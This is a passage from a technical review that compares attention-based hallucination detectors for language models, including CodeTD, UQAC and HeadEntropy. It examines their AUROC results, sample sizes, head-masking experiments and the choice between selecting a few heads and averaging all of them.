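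If the same heads recur on every dataset, one labelled set per model should be enough, and a user with a new dataset could reuse the published choice. The choice of the remaining heads among the ten is more doubtful. A user with labels from two datasets could guard against picking heads that did well by chance by keeping only those that rank near the top on both.

### Single heads across programming languages

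*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of divergence to computer code. Serguei Barannikov worked on both projects. Each prompt describes a programming task, and an answer counts as hallucinated if the code fails its functional tests. The table gives AUROCs for single heads, using the divergence defined above. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of programming tasks.

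| Model | Layer, head | Python | Go | Rust | Java | Lua | MBPP (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 11, 23 | 0.691 | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.654 | – | 0.691 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 30, 11 | 0.675 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.691 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11, 5 | 0.662 | 0.688 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 0.727 | 0.594 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 30, 11 | 0.688 | 0.702 | 0.600 | 0.651 | 0.638 | 0.582 |

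The five columns for individual languages all come from HumanEval and its translations. CodeLlama has no value for Lua because it solved none of the tasks in that language.

Voronkova and colleagues conclude that some heads are systematically good indicators across programming languages. But the five languages share the same problems, so their results are not fully independent evidence. A head that responds to problem difficulty would do well in all five. On MBPP, which has different problems, the AUROC falls below 0.60 for three of the four heads and holds up only for the CodeLlama head.

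Problem difficulty probably explains much of the result. Of the 15 single-head features that Voronkova and colleagues list as the best, nine measure how much the prompt's tokens attend to themselves. Like the prompt's part of the Attention Score, these features have the same value for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They might therefore help predict which problems the model will fail, but they can't help choose between several solutions.

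The effective sample for these features is also much smaller than the number of solutions. The main HumanEval experiment has 25 solutions for each of 164 problems, but a feature of the prompt has only 164 distinct values. DeepSeek-Coder solved about 40 per cent of its attempts. If it solved each problem every time or never, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads could reach an AUROC of about 0.64 by luck. Two of its listed heads, 17 and 23 in layer 12, have AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.641 on HumanEval in Python and 0.582 on MBPP. The MBPP value is above chance, so these heads seem to carry some signal, but much of their apparent strength on HumanEval may be luck.

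Head 11 in layer 30 and head 17 in layer 12 are among the best for both DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder. Magicoder is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder, so these heads evidently remained useful after fine-tuning. Unrelated models don't share any of their best heads.

### A few heads or all of them

Voronkova and colleagues argue against selecting a few best heads. CodeTD computes six features in every head and trains XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, on all the features together. Four of the features are divergences, measured from the prompt and from the answer, and two are average self-attention weights. Some of the divergences count loops in the graph as well as separate parts. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, CodeTD reached an AUROC of 0.864, far above any single head listed for that model.

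This isn't a fair comparison with selection from 100 labels, because the classifier learned from more than 3,000 labelled solutions. A smaller experiment is closer, since it used one solution per HumanEval problem and trained on about 131 in each round of cross-validation. AUROC ranged from 0.683 to 0.839 across five models, so a classifier that uses every head can work with roughly as many labels as TOHA needs. These estimates are rough because each test fold contained only about 33 solutions. For DeepSeek-Coder, the results had a standard deviation of 0.084 across folds.

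Voronkova and colleagues also tested two versions of TOHA on code, one that averages the selected heads and one that trains a classifier on them, and report that CodeTD did better than both. This result may not carry over to answers based on retrieved documents, because a grounded answer repeats or paraphrases part of the prompt, whereas correct code can satisfy its prompt without repeating any of it.

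Their transfer results are weaker evidence about head selection. Across the two benchmarks, CodeTD transferred better than the competing detectors in 80 per cent of cases, although it did worse than when trained and tested on the same benchmark. Voronkova and colleagues contrast this with "per-head methods" such as LapEigvals, which lost 13 to 20 points. But LapEigvals also passes features from all heads to a trained classifier, so its losses can't show that selecting a few heads harms transfer.

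Another experiment tested the detector with attention maps from a model that hadn't written the answer. For code written by StarCoder2-7B, AUROC was 0.825 with StarCoder2's own attention maps and 0.917 with maps from Magicoder, which processed the finished code. The best heads can therefore belong to a different model from the one that wrote the answer. This suggests that the divergence partly measures how well the answer fits the prompt, as well as how uncertain StarCoder2 was when generating it.

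Selecting heads saves computation. When CodeTD used all layers and heads, it raised the average time per solution from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds. Keeping only 5 per cent of the classifier's features caused no significant loss, but that is still about 300 features in a model with 1,024 heads, whereas TOHA computes at most ten.

### Masking heads to test their influence

A high rank in TOHA means that a head's divergence correlates with hallucination, but the head may not affect the answer. One can test whether it does by masking the head, which removes its contribution while the model runs, and checking whether the answers change.

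Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, did this for a different failure, in which a model gives a right answer and then withdraws it when asked whether it is sure. They hid a sentence in an unrelated text of up to 5,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question about it. If the reply was correct, they asked the model to confirm it with "yes" or "no", so "no" was always an error.

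They chose heads by comparing labelled outcomes, as TOHA does, but used a different measure. For each head, they counted how often its most-attended token was "yes" or "no". They then ranked the heads that did this when the model wrongly withdrew its answer. They selected heads using 540 examples with 27 hidden sentences, and ran the masking test on 400 examples with five new hidden sentences.

| Heads masked | Correct answers confirmed |
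|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Top 5 | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |
| Head 23 in layer 11 | 69.0% |
| The same head and head 25 in layer 17 | 72.3% |

Masking five heads cut wrongful withdrawals from 32.5 to 17.5 per cent. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop, because masking random heads in a related experiment made the model confirm fewer correct answers. The effect of a single head is less certain. Its gain of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error, which would be about 2.3 points if the 400 examples were independent. They aren't, because they share five sentences.

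Five heads was also the best of four set sizes on the test examples, so the 15-point gain is probably somewhat too high. The sharp fall at 20 heads shows that adding more heads from a ranking can do harm when the model depends on them, whereas an unnecessary head in a detector only adds noise to an average.

To test whether masking simply made the model say "yes" more often, Singha Roy and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation. The model rejected all of them both with and without the heads masked, so these errors may have been too obvious to reveal a moderate bias. On ordinary question sets, masking made the model slightly more likely to confirm its wrong answers. With masking, the model also confirmed more right answers on easy questions, but fewer on the mathematical problems in MathQA.

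The experiment suggests that a labelled comparison can find heads that influence a model's behaviour, at least in one model and on one narrow task. Detection doesn't require such influence, since a head can respond to an error without causing it. Masking TOHA's recurring heads would show whether they help keep answers grounded. If masking them made no difference, they could still be good detectors, but we would have less reason to expect them to work on a dataset where hallucinations arise differently.

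## Attention entropy: keeping the sharpest heads or averaging all of them

RAUQ and TOHA depend on where a head's attention goes, to the preceding token or to the prompt. Attention entropy measures only how widely a head spreads its attention. For a head with weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ on the $T$ available tokens, the usual (Shannon) entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \log a_j$$

Attention entropy is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\log T$ when all $T$ tokens get the same weight. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80, and three equal weights give 1.10.

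Two label-free methods use entropy for different purposes. UQAC keeps the few heads with the lowest entropy to trace which tokens an answer depends on. HeadEntropy averages over all heads and treats a high value as a sign of error.

### UQAC: the 16 sharpest heads

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UQAC, a method for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's probability is often close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. The probability of the whole response shrinks with every extra word. UQAC therefore searches for the few reasoning tokens that matter most to the answer.

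1. For each token of the answer, the software takes every head's attention weights at the step that predicted it. It sets the weight on the text's first token to zero, reduces the weights on the ten most recent tokens, and rescales the result to sum to 1.
2. It computes the entropy of each head and keeps the $K = 16$ heads with the lowest values, from all layers together.
3. For every earlier token, it takes the highest weight among the 16 heads and adds up these values over the tokens it is tracing.
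4. Up to three reasoning tokens with the highest totals become the next ones to trace. Common function words don't count, and once the chain has five tokens, a total must exceed 0.5.
5. The search repeats until it finds no new reasoning tokens.
6. From the resulting chain, the software keeps up to ten tokens whose last-layer vectors are most similar to those of the answer. It adds up the joint probability of these tokens and the answer over variants that change one token at a time.

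Sixteen heads are 1.6 per cent of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. The selected heads can change from token to token, but this matters less than in RAUQ because the heads' weights don't enter the final score, so two heads that point to the same reasoning token are interchangeable.

Without the adjustments in the first step, many of the sharpest heads, which UQAC keeps, would probably be ones that attend to the first token or to close neighbours. But rescaling can also make a head look sharp when it puts very little weight on the remaining tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its weight on the first token, 0.008 on a distant second token and 0.002 on a distant third. After the adjustment, the last two weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is then only 0.50, although the head originally put just 0.01 of its weight on those two tokens combined.

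Li and colleagues' ablation removes the whole tracing procedure and selects reasoning tokens by similarity alone, so it doesn't separately test the choice of 16 heads or the lowest-entropy rule. Removing the procedure lowered average AUROC across three small models by 0.010 on GSM8K, 0.018 on the harder mathematical problems of MATH and 0.014 on the mixed reasoning tasks of BBH. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, AUROC rose on both mathematical datasets. Repeating the second step with random heads would show whether choosing low-entropy heads helps.

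UQAC is better at producing realistic probabilities than at ranking answers. Its mean AUROC over nine models was 0.613 on GSM8K, 0.695 on MATH and 0.667 on BBH, compared with 0.667, 0.790 and 0.636 for the probability of the whole response. Wrong responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability and so helps that measure rank answers. UQAC's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for the whole-response probability.

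### HeadEntropy: one minus the sum of squared weights

HeadEntropy starts from how easily a head's attention weights change. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, consider the raw scores $x_j$ that a head gives to the tokens before the softmax function converts them into weights. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_i} = a_i(1 - a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j} = -a_i a_j \quad (i \ne j)$$

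These derivatives form a matrix, the softmax Jacobian $J$. Its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal, is

$$\text{tr}(J) = \sum_i a_i(1 - a_i) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2$$

because the weights sum to 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give $1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$, three equal weights give 0.67, and a single weight of 1 gives 0. The trace is the probability that two tokens drawn at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, are different. It also equals $1 - \exp(-H_2)$, where $H_2 = -\log\sum_i a_i^2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, so it always rises with this form of entropy.

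The uncertainty score is the average over all $m$ heads and the $N$ tokens of the answer,

$$U = \frac{1}{mN}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(1 - \sum_j \left(a_{tj}^{(k)}\right)^2\right)$$

It involves no choice of head or layer and adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of generating the answer.

With equal weights, the trace is 0.9 for 10 tokens, 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000. It therefore barely distinguishes broad attention from very broad attention, and depends mostly on how many heads concentrate on a few tokens. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* instead uses $\log T - H$, which is 0 for equal weights at any length.

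Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned facts. A head with a small trace barely changes its attention weights when its raw scores change, so they regard it as settled. If many heads have large traces, the answer is less likely to rest on something the model has learned well. They can therefore treat larger traces as a sign of uncertainty without using labels to choose the direction of the score.

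But the trace only partly determines how training changes a head. By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the raw scores is $J\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a$, so it also depends on how much the attention weights affect the loss. If all the attended tokens have the same value vector, shifting weight between them doesn't change the head's output, so this gradient is zero however diffuse the head is. A small trace also means that the weights are hard to move even if they are wrong, as when a head attends sharply to a misleading token.

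### The test on OLMo-2-1B

Ostmeier and colleagues tested the hypothesis on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They ran each checkpoint on 1,000 TriviaQA questions together with the correct answers, and recorded the answers' probabilities and the trace in every head. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they ranked the examples by how much their log probability rose, and called the top tenth "learned" and the bottom tenth "unlearned". They used the middle 80 per cent as the control group.

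On learned examples, the trace fell below the control at every step, by 0.0035 overall ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$). On unlearned examples, it followed the control. Attention seems to become sharper as a model learns an answer, as the hypothesis predicts. But the trace can range from 0 to almost 1, so the effect is tiny. A detector compares different questions in one finished model, and the trace may vary much more between questions than it did on one question during training.

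The test also doesn't establish the proposed cause. Ostmeier and colleagues didn't measure the gradients, and attention may sharpen simply because the model has become more certain. If weak associations produce diffuse attention, forgetting an answer should also have raised the trace, but it didn't. Because every example contained the correct answer, the test doesn't show that attention is more diffuse when a model writes a wrong one.

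### Results by model

The main evaluation covers five models and five datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, MedMCQA (medical questions), FEVER (fact-checking claims), and MATH. HeadEntropy reached a mean AUROC of 0.736 without training, compared with 0.685 for the Attention Score and 0.646 for token entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. It beat each of the other untrained scores in 17 to 20 of 24 comparisons. The table gives the mean AUROC for each model.

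| Model | HeadEntropy | Token entropy | Best score other than HeadEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | Attention Score, 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | Model's stated confidence, 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | Attention Score, 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | ICR, 0.773 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.536 | 0.723 | Token entropy, 0.723 |

ICR measures how information flows between layers as the model updates its hidden states. It does best on Gemma but is worse than chance on all three Qwen3 models.

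HeadEntropy's lead depends heavily on Qwen3, which supplies three of the five models. If each model family counts equally, its mean AUROC falls to 0.694, only slightly above token entropy's 0.675. In Ostmeier and colleagues' own figures, HeadEntropy's AUROC differs by 0.285 between the best and worst models, while token entropy's differs by only 0.147, so the figures don't support their statement that HeadEntropy varies least across models.

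The Attention Score might also do better at another layer. Ostmeier and colleagues compute it at 80 per cent of the depth, about layer 26 of 32, although its inventors recommend layers 19 to 23.

Length could explain part of the difference between models. Qwen3 and Gemma write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before most answers, whereas Llama answers directly. Li and colleagues found that wrong responses tend to be longer. If this also holds here, the tokens of a wrong answer would have more text to attend to, which would tend to raise their traces. HeadEntropy would then partly measure how long the model reasoned. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* found that response length had little predictive value, but it checked this on short trivia answers from Llama-3.2-3B.

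### What a trained probe adds

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a sparse logistic probe, with a lasso penalty, on the separate values of all heads and compared it with the same kind of probe on other features. The table gives mean AUROC.

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states, last layer | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.82 | 0.65 |
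| ICR | 0.77 | 0.49 |

On a dataset it was trained on, HeadEntropy's AUROC is about 0.13 higher than that of the plain average. The gain may be somewhat smaller in a strict comparison, because only three of the five datasets had training examples, and FEVER, the hardest for the untrained scores, wasn't among them. On a new dataset, HeadEntropy does no better than the plain average.

The paper's figures for the hidden-state probe on new datasets conflict, with 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in the appendix. The appendix lists 0.74 for HeadEntropy's own trained probe, so the main text may have reported that result for the wrong probe. With either figure, HeadEntropy's untrained average, at 0.736, roughly matches or beats the hidden-state probe. But that probe reads the last layer, which did no better than a random layer in the sweep by Lee and colleagues, so a better layer might narrow any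 gap.

The models also differ in a way that the overall means don't show. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained probe reached 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.739 on MedMCQA, so this model's heads evidently carry a useful signal that the plain average largely loses. In an earlier version of the study, a probe trained on one of these three datasets still had a mean AUROC of 0.68 on the other two. This is well above the plain average's 0.536, although the two figures don't cover the same datasets. Labels from another dataset may therefore help with this model.

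### Which heads the sparse probe uses

Ostmeier and colleagues report the depth of the most influential layers but not which heads recur across datasets. They identified these layers using SHAP values, which estimate how much each head contributes to the probe's prediction. The layers with above-average values had a mean relative depth of 0.46 to 0.57 in the Qwen3 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 0.33 on TriviaQA, 0.47 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on MedMCQA.

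A mean depth near 0.5 is weak evidence that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers, because influential layers scattered evenly over the model would have the same mean. The lower values for Llama do suggest that its earlier layers matter more. In another test, Ostmeier and colleagues started with the last layers and added five more at a time. AUROC rose, then levelled off well before they had included every layer, so the remaining layers added little new information.

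*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* found that removing heads did surprisingly little harm to its probe. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.858 with all heads, 0.872 without the 50 most heavily weighted heads, 0.849 without the early layers and 0.844 without the middle layers. Removing the late layers raised it slightly. The most heavily weighted heads are therefore replaceable. No head was selected on all four datasets, and this replaceability fits the idea that lasso selections differ between datasets partly because many heads are near-duplicates.

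Some of the signal exists before the model answers. In the earlier version of their study, Ostmeier and colleagues trained probes only on the attention of the question's tokens and reached a mean AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for hidden states. So HeadEntropy's features may partly reflect how hard a question is for the model, as many of CodeTD's best features seem to.

### When diffuse attention goes with right answers

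HeadEntropy's fixed direction is doubtful for individual heads. In the earlier version of the paper, Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledged that their theory doesn't fully explain why some heads shift the probe's prediction towards "right" and others towards "wrong".

More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, averaged attention entropy over heads and trained a classifier on mathematical answers from two small Qwen2.5 models. A high maximum entropy during the response predicted a wrong answer, but the mean entropy had the opposite sign. Mean entropy alone might still rise with wrong answers, because the two features are related and a classifier can use one to correct the other. The larger model also had only 254 answers. Still, the result is a reason to check the direction on a few labelled answers before relying on entropy.

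Averaging the heads of a single layer gave a much stronger result. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the mean entropy of the last token's attention in the first layer reached an AUROC of 0.941 with Llama-3.1-8B on questions from HaluEval, which come with a passage of evidence. The paper attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. The effect disappeared on datasets without such a passage.

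However, attention entropy in the first layer can't measure whether the passage supports the answer, because the last token's query there depends only on that token and its position. The entropy may instead reflect a superficial difference, such as right and wrong answers ending in different kinds of token. Comparing answers of equal length that end in the same token would test this.

### Why a plain average can match learned weights

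A learned probe gives more weight to the heads that worked best on its training data, which helps only if the same heads work best on the new data. Suppose two heads have independent noise. On the training dataset, wrong and right answers differ on average by 1.0 standard deviation in one head and 0.2 in the other, and on a new dataset the two values are swapped. The best weights for the training data give an AUROC of 0.76 there but only 0.61 on the new dataset. Equal weights give 0.73 on both.

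Equal weights work here because wrong answers shift the entropy of both heads in the same direction. If wrong answers instead raised one head's entropy by half a standard deviation and lowered the other's by the same amount, the average would have an AUROC of 0.50, while suitable learned weights would give 0.69. Opposing shifts like these could explain why the average fails on Llama-3.1-8B although a trained probe works.

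Averaging heads can help with entropy, but it hides the signal that RAUQ uses, because RAUQ needs a head that normally attends to the preceding token and most heads do so only weakly. Entropy doesn't depend on which token a head attends to, so small changes across many heads can add up. With 32 heads and independent noise, a difference of one standard deviation in a single head gives the average an AUROC of only 0.55, whereas a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in every head gives 0.79. If the noise in any two heads has a correlation of 0.3, the AUROC of 0.79 falls to 0.60.

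Keeping only the sharpest heads, as UQAC does, would probably weaken HeadEntropy, because the 16 lowest traces among 1,024 are likely to be close to zero for both right and wrong answers. Ostmeier and colleagues also found that the heads with the highest entropy contributed most to their trained probe for OLMo-2-1B.

Averaging thus has good support for Qwen3 and some for Gemma, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. In the base version of that model, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging hid the drop in attention to the preceding token. So selecting heads may matter more in Llama than in Qwen3, but Ostmeier and colleagues didn't include RAUQ in their comparison.
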